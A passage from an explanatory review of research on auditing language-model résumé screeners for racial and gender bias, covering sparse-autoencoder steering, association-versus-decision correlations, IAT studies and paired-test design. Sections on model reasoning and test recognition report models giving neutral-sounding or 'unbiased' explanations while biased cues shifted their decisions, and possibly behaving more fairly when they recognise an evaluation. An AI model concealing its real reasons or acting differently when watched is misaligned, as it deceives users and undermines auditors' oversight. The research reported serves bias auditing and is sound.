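It isn't clear why Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred so much better than Nguyen and Tan's. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, a single direction for each characteristic, and corrections at every layer and token, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of directions at one layer and one token. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time. Until one does, an employer shouldn't assume that an edit tested with one prompt will work with another, even if only the layout differs.

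### A bias that the race features did not carry

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) combined all three kinds of evidence. They used sparse autoencoders to look for race-related features in two Gemma-2 models, and in each found one that responded strongly to "African American" in hospital notes. The same features also responded to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration, an association that is a concern for hospital use.

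The researchers first tested the features by steering, using 500 summaries of hospital stays and asking the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature for Black patients raised the share of Yes answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening features for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

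These effects are very large, but they don't measure how the models treat real notes about Black patients. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly for how often it produced a Yes answer. The feature also responds to violence and arrests, so strengthening it may have signaled violence as well as race.

They then ran paired tests on more realistic tasks, such as judging whether a patient's notes showed signs of a particular condition, or deciding whether to give pain medication. The two versions of each case differed only in the patient's stated race. The gap between the two versions' scores for Yes was statistically significant in all five combinations of task and model. Four of the gaps had an absolute size between 0.15 and 0.20, enough to move a 50% chance of a Yes by four or five percentage points. The largest, for uterine fibroids, was 0.51. The direction varied, and in one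 of the two pain-medication tests the model was more likely to give medication to Black patients.

Finally, the researchers set the race-related features to zero, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. This changed the scores by between 0.01% and 2.9%. The racial gap narrowed by 0.05 (about a tenth) for uterine fibroids and by 0.03 (about a sixth) for gestational hypertension. It did not change in the other three tests. Removing the features at five layers at once worked no better. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

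This is the fourth case in the table, where the paired test finds a bias that does not act through the measured directions. The patient's race must have influenced the answer through features the researchers had not labelled as racial, or through activity the autoencoder did not capture. The researchers suggest that race may be entangled with clinical concepts in complicated cases. Their autoencoders may also have been a poor fit, since other researchers had trained them on the versions of Gemma from before instruction tuning.

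Erasure did work on a simpler task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the patient was Black 88% of the time. Erasing the feature reduced this to 46%, while instructing the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. An auditor who tested only invented patients would have concluded that the feature caused the model's racial bias and expected erasure to work on real hospital notes too.

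## Whether measured associations predict biased decisions

An employer choosing between several models may want to measure how strongly each one associates groups with traits instead of running a thorough paired test. Measuring associations takes only a few hundred short prompts, whereas a thorough paired test has to cover every job, prompt and document layout the screener will handle. Associations can substitute for the test only if models with stronger associations also tend to have larger decision gaps. Steering and erasure can't show this, because they test what a direction does inside one model. Researchers have instead measured associations and decisions in many systems and calculated the correlation between them, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship.

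### Word embeddings and the systems built on them

For years, researchers who removed bias from word embeddings assumed that software using those embeddings would become fairer too. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption by measuring associations in embeddings with WEAT, then training a system on the same embeddings and measuring the system's bias.

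To get embeddings with many levels of bias, the researchers made some more biased and others less. One method removed from the training text either sentences that fitted a stereotype or sentences that contradicted it. The other moved pairs of words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart after training. After each change, the researchers again measured bias in the embeddings' associations and in the systems' decisions. They compared hundreds of systems in all.

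One task was coreference resolution, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The receptionist thanked the mechanic because she had fixed the car", a biased system may link "she" to the receptionist instead of the mechanic. The researchers compared performance on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes with performance on sentences that contradict them. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and the researchers compared performance on tweets aimed at different groups. For both tasks, they measured precision (the share of the system's positive answers that were right) and recall (the share of true cases it found).

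WEAT scores had no consistent relationship with bias across the experiments. In coreference, they correlated moderately and positively with bias for embeddings made with the word2vec algorithm, but not significantly for those made with the fastText algorithm. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with the gap in recall was moderately positive when the researchers had moved the words and moderately negative when they had removed sentences. The Spanish results showed no positive correlation for gender under any condition. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers to test applications directly and stop using WEAT to measure progress in removing bias.

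The choice of embedding algorithm could reverse the system's bias. Before any changes to the embeddings, the English hate-speech detector was 10 points more precise for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women when it used fastText, and 4 points less precise when it used word2vec.

### Matching the association to the decision

A weak correlation may only mean that the two tests measured different stereotypes. One WEAT word list, for example, compares mathematics with the arts, while the coreference test is about jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with WEAT lists drawn from the same data as the test of the finished system. They made 45 versions of the embeddings with different levels of bias and added a comparison of tweets resembling White and African American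 English. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and the system's bias.

| Bias in the finished system | Original word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Coreference, gender** | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| **Hate speech, gender** | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| **Hate speech, race** | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The coreference result is a serious objection to the claim in the earlier paper's title. An association test can closely track a system's bias if it measures the association the system uses.

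But Katô and Miyao changed two things at once, because in the matched experiments they also used the matched words to make the embeddings more or less biased. They therefore strengthened or weakened the link between gender and particular jobs, then checked whether two measures of that link moved together. The result shows that deliberately changing an association can change a system's errors, but it is weaker evidence that WEAT could rank embeddings that nobody had altered in this way. The level of the WEAT score is also a poor guide, because embeddings that scored zero still produced a performance gap of around 0.1 in coreference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

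Matching helped much less with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, so the system's answer depends on more than the associations of single words. They expected stronger associations to push precision and recall in opposite directions. All eight relevant WEAT correlations had the expected sign, so the relationship may be real but weak. Only one was statistically significant, even before correction for multiple tests.

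How well an internal audit predicts biased decisions also depends on the text used for the audit. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied versions of a language model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies, and measured how easily a probe could extract gender from the model's representations. This measurement explained 57% of the variation in one measure of the models' bias at predicting occupations (a correlation of about 0.75) when it was taken on the biographies, but only 2.5% (about 0.16) when it was taken on the coreference sentences. An employer who audits a screener's activations should therefore use résumés, preferably from the jobs it is hiring for.

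Measurements of decisions can be just as fragile. For each occupation, Orgad and Belinkov compared the gender gap in the model's precision with women's share of the training biographies. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, in which over 90% of the nurses were women. When they balanced the test set to include equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the correlation became −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the method. Precision depends on how common each group is in the test data, so a gap in precision can change direction without any change in the model. A paired test avoids this problem because every case appears once for each group.

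### Eight current models and Chilean surnames

The experiment with Chilean surnames also looked for this relationship across its eight chatbots. Seven associated elite surnames with high status to a statistically significant degree, while equivalence tests showed that five had decision gaps smaller than 0.10 standard deviations. Abdullah X calculated a correlation of 0.201 between the strength of a model's association and the size of its decision gap, and concluded that association did not reliably predict decisions.

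Abdullah X measured elicited associations, not activations, so the study doesn't show whether an internal audit of these models would have predicted their decisions.

Eight models are also far too few to estimate a correlation. The usual confidence interval starts by transforming *r* to a scale on which its errors are roughly bell-shaped:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)] = 0.204

standard error = 1/√(*n* − 3) = 1/√5 = 0.447.

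The 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.67 to 1.08, which corresponds to a correlation between −0.59 and 0.79. The data are compatible with an association test that predicts decisions well, or with one that tends to give higher bias scores to models whose decisions are less biased. An auditor would need about 100 models to estimate a correlation of this size to within 0.2.

The sign of the correlation also depends on how the decision gaps are measured. It is positive when the gaps are in points, but about −0.19 when each gap is relative to the spread of the model's own scores. Abdullah X also compared 80 combinations of surname pair and model and found a correlation of 0.065. Treating these combinations as independent gives an interval from −0.16 to 0.28, which would rule out a strong relationship. But they come from the same eight models, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

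The size of the study's decision gaps is better evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association. Even when the prompt allowed it to decline, it inferred high status from every elite surname, but it declined to infer anything from the common ones. Yet its decisions barely differed between the two groups of surnames. Four other models, including Qwen 3.7 Max, always declined when they could, and Qwen's decisions were also equivalent for the two groups. A strong association is therefore not enough to produce a decision gap, even if it appears in a model's answers when the model could have declined.

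That conclusion may not extend to every task. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main prompts told the models how to weight them, so a surname had little room to affect the decision. Removing the weights produced no significant gap after correction for multiple tests. Abdullah X also planned repeat runs and an English version, but cancelled them when spending passed a preset limit of $6.75.

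### Studies that find a link

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, reached a more worrying conclusion. They gave eight models lists of words and asked them to match each word to one of two groups. GPT-4, for instance, matched "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects. The association score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts 1:

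5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means every match fits the stereotype. The models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

For the decision test, the models wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned them to different roles. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia to lead a workshop on weddings and Ben to lead one on management. It also recommended Black candidates for secretarial jobs and White candidates for executive ones more often than the reverse. Decisions were biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the associations. The models could write different profiles for the two people, so this was not a strict paired test.

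A model can have biased associations and make biased decisions without the first predicting the second. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, tests whether they are linked in GPT-4. A one-point rise in the association score went with 2.68 times the odds of a discriminatory decision (confidence interval about 2.1 to 3.4). If the chance of a discriminatory decision was 50% with no association, it would be 73% with a complete association.

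The effect is substantial, but GPT-4 wrote its word associations before making the decision in the same prompt, so the associations could have influenced the decision. A model screening job applicants would not normally do the association task first. The analysis also compares different prompts to one model, so it can't show whether models with stronger associations make more biased decisions. Across the eight models, larger ones tended to have stronger associations, but decision bias appeared unrelated to size.

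Bai and colleagues report that word associations predicted GPT-4's decisions better than embeddings did. The embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, and the researchers had no access to GPT-4's internals, so this result is not evidence against reading a model's activations.

The form of the decision also mattered. When GPT-4 judged one person at a time, it agreed to favourable assignments at similar rates for marginalised groups (97%) and other groups (93%), but for unfavourable assignments the rates were 85% and 59%. These yes-or-no answers were less biased overall than the choices between two people, as Bai and colleagues say, but the gap for unfavourable assignments is large. Deciding only whom to interview resembles the favourable case, so an employer has more reason to worry about a model's associations if it also uses the model to steer applicants towards lower-status jobs.

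Other researchers have found that a model's biases persist when it is prompted to do a task. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four open models on coreference sentences about 40 occupations. They determined each model's choice first from the probabilities it gave to the two possible occupations, then from its answer to a multiple-choice prompt. With each method, they calculated how much more often the model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The correlation between the two sets of gender gaps was at least 0.94 in every model. An earlier study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), also found a high correlation.

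These correlations are much higher than the others partly because the two measurements are so similar. Both are outputs, and both use the same sentences and formula. Comparing them is more like asking a person one question in two ways than predicting a hiring decision from a word association. Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim that one bias causes the other.

The correlations compare occupations within a model, but an employer choosing a model needs to know which one has the largest gaps overall. The table gives the average size of each model's gender gap, ignoring its direction.

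| Model | Gap from probabilities | Gap in multiple choice, with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 34.1% | 29.2% |
| **Falcon 40B** | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 22.0% | 11.2% |

Llama 3 70B was the least biased on both measures, but the other three models ranked in a different order on each. Llama 3 8B had the largest gap on the first measure and the second smallest on the other. Four models are too few to tell whether the first measure is useful for ranking models.

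The gap in Llama 3 70B also roughly halved, although the pattern across occupations stayed almost the same. A correlation doesn't reflect that reduction because it ignores scale. If a prompt cut every gap to a tenth of its size, the correlation between the old and new gaps would be 1, but far fewer people would be affected.

The amount of evidence given to the models may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Half of the pronoun sentences were ambiguous, so the pronoun could refer to either person, and the other half had only one correct reading. When Llama 3 8B answered without examples, its average gap was 49% on the ambiguous sentences and 7% on the clear ones. Stereotypes seem to have much more influence when nothing else in the text settles the answer. The Chilean profiles supplied plenty of relevant evidence, while Bai and colleagues asked who should lead a workshop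 but gave little information about who would do it better. A screener may therefore be less fair to applicants whose résumés have little detail, so a paired test should include some sparse résumés.

### How measurement error hides a relationship

A weak correlation can also result from unreliable measurements. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation between models that reflects real differences. The rest is error. If the errors in two measures are random and unrelated, then

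observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

Random errors add spread to each measure without making the two move together, so they pull the observed correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. Suppose the association test has a reliability of 0.5 and the measured decision gap has a reliability of 0.4. If the true correlation were 1, the observed correlation would average about 0.45, the square root of 0.5 × 0.4. If the true correlation were 0.5, it would average about 0.22, close to the value in the Chilean study.

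Association tests appear to be unreliable. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) compared bias measures for models such as BERT and found that many were incompatible with each other. Results depended heavily on the sentence templates, the words chosen to represent each group, and how researchers extracted embeddings. In the work on GPT-4, the correlation between word associations and embeddings rose from 0.36 for individual prompts to 0.72 for averages over many prompts. Averaging out random error would produce such a rise, though other factors may also have contributed.

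Decision gaps can also be unreliable, particularly when they are small. In the Chilean study, the confidence interval for GPT-5.4 Nano's gap was more than 11 points wide. The widths of the eight intervals imply that chance alone would typically give the models' gaps a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Abdullah X observed only 0.7 points. The gaps in points therefore contain almost no usable information about which models are more biased, and no association test could have predicted their order. Much of the sampling error comes from the two GPT-5.4 models. Several of the others had precisely estimated gaps near zero, which is good evidence of equal treatment but leaves little variation to predict.

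Because of attenuation, a weak measured correlation doesn't establish that associations and decisions are unrelated. But attenuation doesn't explain the moderate negative correlations that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found in some conditions, because random error shrinks a positive correlation without systematically making it negative. Correcting for attenuation doesn't make a small study more informative. With the reliabilities in the example, the correction would raise the Chilean correlation from 0.20 to 0.45, but its confidence interval would extend well beyond the possible range of −1 to 1.

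An employer gains little from correcting the correlation for the score's unreliability, because it has only the unreliable score to use. The observed correlation therefore determines how well the employer can choose. A correlation of 0.45 would leave about 80% of the variation in decision gaps unexplained.

### Recruiters and the Implicit Association Test

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether measured associations predict biased decisions in people. The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which inspired WEAT, asks people to sort words and names quickly using two keys. Someone who is slower when a group shares a key with favourable words has a negative implicit association with that group. The test is meant to detect attitudes that people would not admit to, but its value to an employer depends on whether it predicts how people treat others.

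Rooth (2010), in *Automatic associations and discrimination in hiring*, tested whether recruiters' implicit associations predicted whom they invited to interviews. Rooth first ran correspondence experiments in Sweden, recording which employers invited fictitious applicants with Arab or Muslim names and which invited those with Swedish names. Some of the recruiters then took an Implicit Association Test (IAT). The probability that a recruiter had invited an applicant with an Arab or Muslim name was five percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the recruiter's negative association with Arab-Muslim men.

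The working-paper version of *Automatic associations and discrimination in hiring* (2010) adds that implicit stereotypes did not predict how recruiters treated applicants with Swedish names. This makes it less likely that recruiters with high scores were simply stricter with all applicants. Recruiters' stated views of the groups were only weakly related to their implicit stereotypes. A similar hiring experiment, *Automatically Activated Stereotypes and Differential Treatment Against the Obese in Hiring*, also found a link between recruiters' implicit stereotypes and their callbacks.

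Rooth's five-point change looks smaller when expressed as a correlation. If recruiters invited 20% of the applicants with Arab or Muslim names, the standard deviation of their yes-or-no decisions would be 0.4, and a five-point change would correspond to a correlation of about 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. A five-point gap matters to applicants, but a score with that correlation would not reliably identify which recruiters discriminate.

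Larger reviews have also found modest correlations, though researchers disagree about their size. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) combined 122 research reports and found that IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions. Self-reported attitudes had a higher average correlation, 0.361, but predicted less well on socially sensitive subjects. *Predicting ethnic and racial discrimination* (2013), by Oswald and colleagues, found an average of about 0.15 for racial and ethnic discrimination, compared with the earlier review's figure of about 0.24 for attitudes and stereotypes about Black and White people. The figures differ mainly because Oswald and colleagues included many results for which theory gave no reason to expect a correlation. They also pointed out that only a handful of studies had tested the IAT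 in real settings, as Rooth did.

Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, analysed 217 reports with 36,071 participants. After accounting for self-reported attitudes, they found that people one standard deviation higher on the IAT were on average 0.14 standard deviations higher on the measure of behaviour. The equivalent figure for self-reports, after accounting for the IAT, was 0.11. Results varied greatly between studies. Replication Index's *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT* (2019) disputes that these findings vindicate the test, and quotes the sceptics' view that it offers "little insight into who will discriminate against whom". It puts the figure for race at about 0.1 and warns that even this may be too high if journals were more likely to publish positive results.

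Both sides could accept that implicit associations are somewhat related to behaviour on average, and that an individual's score only weakly predicts that person's decisions. Attenuation from measurement error probably explains part of this weakness, because these studies have so few replies from each recruiter. The shortage of replies also makes indirect tests somewhat appealing for studying people, but an auditor can measure a model's decision gap directly.

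## Whether a paired test predicts treatment in use

A clean paired test is useful to an employer only if its result also holds for the screener's own prompt and real applications. Researchers have found that several ordinary changes can make a gap appear, disappear or switch direction.

### Company details and selective hiring

Karvonen and Marks started from two earlier test designs in which a short instruction against discrimination had removed most of the bias. They made the prompts more realistic by adding the company details described above or telling the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. They ran these versions with four anti-bias instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles, and averaged the results.

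Models that showed little bias under the simple prompts had gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates under the realistic ones. The gaps appeared in both open models and commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and they consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Twelve points was the largest gap across many combinations of model and context, so most were smaller. But the details in the prompts interacted unpredictably, so an employer can't assume that two realistic prompts will give the same result.

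The realistic prompts may have exposed an existing bias more than they created a new one, because the open models had accepted nearly everyone under the simple prompts. If a Black-associated name adds 0.5 to the log odds of a Yes, a model that accepts 95% of White-named candidates will accept 96.9% of Black-named ones, a gap of about 2 points. If a stricter prompt lowers the rate for White-named candidates to 50%, the rate for Black-named candidates will be 62%, a gap of 12 points, even though the name's effect on the log odds is the same. An auditor can't tell from interview rates alone how much of the increase this explains, but can avoid the problem by running the test at about the acceptance rate the employer expects to use.

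Some results are more stable. *Auditing large language models*, the published version of the teacher-hiring study by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, reports that the models' slight preference for women and non-White candidates persisted across several variations of the experiment.

### The reasons a model gives

An employer may not be able to catch bias in use by reading the model's reasoning. In some runs, Karvonen and Marks had models explain their thinking before answering, and the models gave neutral-sounding reasons even when changing the demographic signal changed the decision. Almost any résumé contains a reason to accept the candidate and a reason not to, so each explanation can look sensible by itself, and the bias appears only when someone compares the two versions.

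Newer models have the same problem on other tasks. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), coding agents graded texts that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to texts attributed to more capable models, and mostly gave the user no sign that the labels had influenced them. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

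Models differ in how much they disclose about their reasons. When an estimate would decide whether money went to a good or a bad cause, Qwen models often said they were aiming for the good cause, while Claude models adjusted their estimates and still described them as unbiased. For the commercial models, Betley and colleagues mostly had summaries of the reasoning, which could leave out an admission. An employer who finds race mentioned as a reason for a rejection has good evidence of a problem, but finding no mention of it is very weak evidence that the model is fair.

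### Names, dialect and other cues

Most paired tests of screeners use names, but a model can also infer group membership from an applicant's writing or from earlier messages. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cue using 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked three models for medical, salary or legal advice that should not depend on the user's race or gender. The cues for race were a first name, an explicit label, a previous conversation with a real user, and a translation of the question into African American English.

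For every question, they calculated how much each cue changed the answer compared with no cue. They then correlated these changes between cues across questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues changed the same answers in the same pattern.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| **Same race, names from different lists** | 0.99 |
| **Same race, previous conversations from different datasets** | 0.92 |
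| **Same race, name and explicit label** | 0.84 |
| **Same race, previous conversation and another kind of cue** | 0.70 |
| **Same race, dialect and another kind of cue** | 0.49 |
| **Black and White users, same kind of cue** | 0.98 |

The choice of names hardly mattered, but using another kind of cue instead of a name mattered a great deal. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a prompt signals identity affects the model more than which group it signals. Part of the difference between kinds of cue probably has nothing to do with identity. Some cues were previous conversations, including one about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power, and putting any long conversation before a medical question could change the answer. Black and White versions of a cue share such effects, which helps explain the correlation of 0.98.

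The gaps between Black and White users are more relevant to an auditor because each one compares the two groups under the same kind of cue. With names and previous conversations, the average answers were usually about the same for both groups. Dialect and explicit labels produced differences more often. Legal advice from GPT-5.2 favoured Black users under some cues and White users under others. A test with names that finds no gap therefore doesn't rule one out when applicants reveal their background in another way.

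According to Lukk's summary in *FairFund-Bench* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that models openly expressed positive attitudes about African Americans but associated highly negative ones with African American English. Training on human feedback appeared to widen the difference. That work covered older models, but Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that dialect is still worth testing separately. Dialect matters less for résumés, which people usually write in standard English, than for cover letters and recorded interviews. An employer might also argue that standard English is relevant to some jobs, but it could not argue that a name is.

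### Rating applicants or ranking them

The employer could ask the model to judge applicants one at a time or to rank a group of them. Lukk tested whether this choice affects bias, using requests for charitable aid instead of job applications. Fourteen models read 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, under names that signalled race and gender. They rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the people in a group.

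The models favoured minority claimants in the ratings but penalised some groups in the rankings. The reversal did not appear in every group. Black claimants had an advantage of 0.09 points in the ratings and no detectable penalty in the rankings, where the largest penalty, 0.067 positions, was for Asian claimants. Appeals in which the need had an outside cause did better than those in which the claimant was at fault, and this effect was roughly ten times as large as the demographic effects.

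Vohra and Ravikiran then tested whether ratings and rankings would give different results in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models and found no reversal. The difference between the rating and ranking results for Black-named job applicants was 0.01, but the interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, so this test alone could not rule out a reversal of the size Lukk reported.

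When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the five models Lukk's original aid requests, the estimates pointed in the same directions as before but were too imprecise to count as a replication. The original result may depend on something about charitable aid, or on the instructions, since Vohra and Ravikiran let the models rank applicants as equal. It could also be partly due to chance.

Candidates whom the prompt listed first finished 0.11 positions higher on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender in the rankings, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants should therefore shuffle the list and repeat the ranking. Submitting each résumé separately avoids the problem.

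### Making a finding of no gap more convincing

A paired test might show no gap because the model is fair, because the sample is too small, or because identical résumés make a tie the only sensible answer. Vohra and Ravikiran used several checks to distinguish these explanations, and an employer could use the same checks.

Their *disguised bundles* avoid showing the model identical candidates. Each prompt contains four applicants of different quality, and the researchers rotate the applicants' races across prompts. A simplified version needs four prompts.

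| Prompt | Strongest profile | Second | Third | Weakest profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| **2** | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| **3** | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| **4** | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |

Each race has each level of quality once. A model that ranks only by quality gives each group an average position of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5. If the model instead moves the Black-named applicant down one place wherever possible, that applicant's positions are 3, 2, 4 and 4, which average 3.25. The bias shows up in the averages, although no single prompt looks like an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran also balanced the order in which the applicants appeared.

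As a control, the researchers ran *placebo bundles*, in which they took four names from the same race and gender and assigned them to meaningless groups. Any gap between those groups must be a false alarm, so the placebo bundles show how often the method produces false alarms.

*Planted disparities* test whether the analysis can detect a gap known to exist. The researchers added artificial disparities to the triage rankings and tried to recover them. For a planted disparity of 0.50, they recovered 0.48, with an interval well above zero. For one of 0.10, they recovered 0.08, but the interval included zero. The method was reliable only for disparities of at least 0.25, which is much larger than the effects Lukk had reported. Because the researchers planted the disparities in the rankings, this check covers only the statistics and can't show whether the prompts would bring out a bias that the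 model has in use.

The strongest evidence comes from the *equivalence tests*. Vohra and Ravikiran chose Lukk's largest ranking effect, 0.067 positions, as the margin. An effect of that size would move an applicant down one place in about one ranking out of fifteen. Their first estimate for hiring was too imprecise to exclude it, so they collected rankings for another 12,000 applicant slots. The new estimate was 0.008, with a standard error of about 0.0265. At the 5% level, the test requires the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors to be inside the margin:

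0.008 + 1.645 × 0.0265 ≈ 0.052 < 0.067.

The researchers could therefore exclude an effect as large as the one Lukk found, at least for Black-named applicants in these hiring rankings. They decided to collect more data after seeing the first estimate, which makes the result slightly less convincing than a test planned from the start. They could exclude only effects larger than 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 positions in triage, so a penalty of the published size remains possible in both.

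An effect can also pass an equivalence test without being zero. In the hiring ratings, the small advantage for Black-named applicants passed with a margin of 0.090 points, even though its ordinary confidence interval barely excluded zero. The margins came from another study's results. An employer should choose a margin based on how much harm it would tolerate, such as a one-percentage-point difference in interview rates.

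In one of their own checks, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring prompts and seemed to find a gap of 0.32 against Black-named applicants. But the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under both sets of names, the effect of the new wording was −0.01. An auditor who tests only part of a balanced set therefore has to balance that part again.

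### Whether models behave better when they recognise a test

The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested usually recognised the obvious bias tests, and auditors worry that models answer more carefully when they recognise a test than they would in use. But the measured recognition rate depends on how the auditor asks about it. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the models identified 70% of the disguised bundles as fairness tests, but also 74% of the placebo bundles, which contained no racial or gender comparison. When the models described the purpose in their own words, only 2% of their answers for the disguised bundles mentioned a fairness test.

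Whether a model recognizes a paired test matters to the employer only if recognition lowers the measured bias. Lukk found some evidence that it does. The racial disparity was $36 when models divided money among people whose appeals differed only in the name, but $121, or about 5% of an equal share among four people, when the appeals also differed in other ways. Lukk also cites Gao and Kreiss (2025), who found that prompts resembling evaluations drew more socially desirable answers about gender. But models may give equal shares for identical appeals because that is the sensible answer, as a tie is for identical résumés, and not because they recognize a test.

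Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tried to isolate the effect by making a person's identity harder to notice. They first recorded models' decisions on 100 everyday dilemmas with no information about race or gender. They then either stated the person's identity outright or gave the model a logic puzzle whose only solution revealed it. Where a model had originally chosen the option that benefited the person, the share of decisions that switched against them was 4.4 percentage points higher with the puzzle than with the stated identity. The share that switched in the person's favour was only 0.9 points higher. All but one of the 13 models in the main analysis solved more than 93% of the hardest puzzles, so failure to understand the puzzles is unlikely to explain the difference.

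Shafiei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to be fair when they saw explicit labels. They argue that a general disturbance from the puzzle would have increased both kinds of switch. That doesn't follow if solving a hard puzzle makes a model less generous to everyone. On average, models became less favourable to every racial and gender group, including men and White people, so much of the change was not a gap between groups. However, three models, including GPT-4o, became more favourable when the label was hidden. An equally hard puzzle about something irrelevant, such as favourite colours, would help separate the two explanations.

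Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings are the best evidence against the idea that recognizing a test suppresses bias. The models seldom mentioned a test, so a substantial suppressed bias should have appeared, yet the hiring rankings showed no gap. This evidence covers five models and twelve basic résumés, so recognition may still matter elsewhere. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps under realistic prompts, which could be a sign that recognition suppresses bias, but the added details also changed the acceptance rate and the task.

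An auditor can reduce the risk that a model behaves differently in a test than in use by using the employer's real prompt and submitting one realistic résumé at a time. The input then contains little that distinguishes the test from ordinary use, though the test may still not predict how the model treats real applicants.

### Opposite gaps that cancel out

A representative test can still mislead an employer who looks only at the overall gap. *Automating inequality?*, a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, had language models both write and screen résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. The average gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in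 some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

In expert comments for SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), the AI researcher Carlos Carrasco Farré reports that in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. He also reports a difference in scores of about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. Carrasco Farré suggests that such opposite effects explain why earlier studies disagreed. They may explain some of the disagreement, but the studies also used different models and asked them to make different decisions.

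Telling the models to be neutral had little effect, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. The pattern varied between models and depended on whether gender was signalled by a name or stated explicitly, so an employer shouldn't assume that its own screener disadvantages women in technical jobs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and Wang and colleagues both found that many models favour women overall.

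The remedy is to test each occupation separately, which takes more pairs. If the name changes the decision in about 10% of pairs, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 4.8-point gap is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.048² ≈ 340 pairs.

An employer that hires for a few kinds of job can easily do this. An employer that tests 98 occupations should expect about five false alarms at the usual 5% significance level and should correct for them.

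### Applicants who use AI to write their résumés

In the same study, a classifier could identify the intended gender of AI-written résumés 81% of the time, even after the researchers removed direct references to gender. If applicants use AI to write their résumés and the screener favors the wording AI produces for men, a paired test that changes only the name will miss the resulting disadvantage for women. Giving the writing model more detail about the applicant's education and experience reduced some of the differences between men's and women's résumés.

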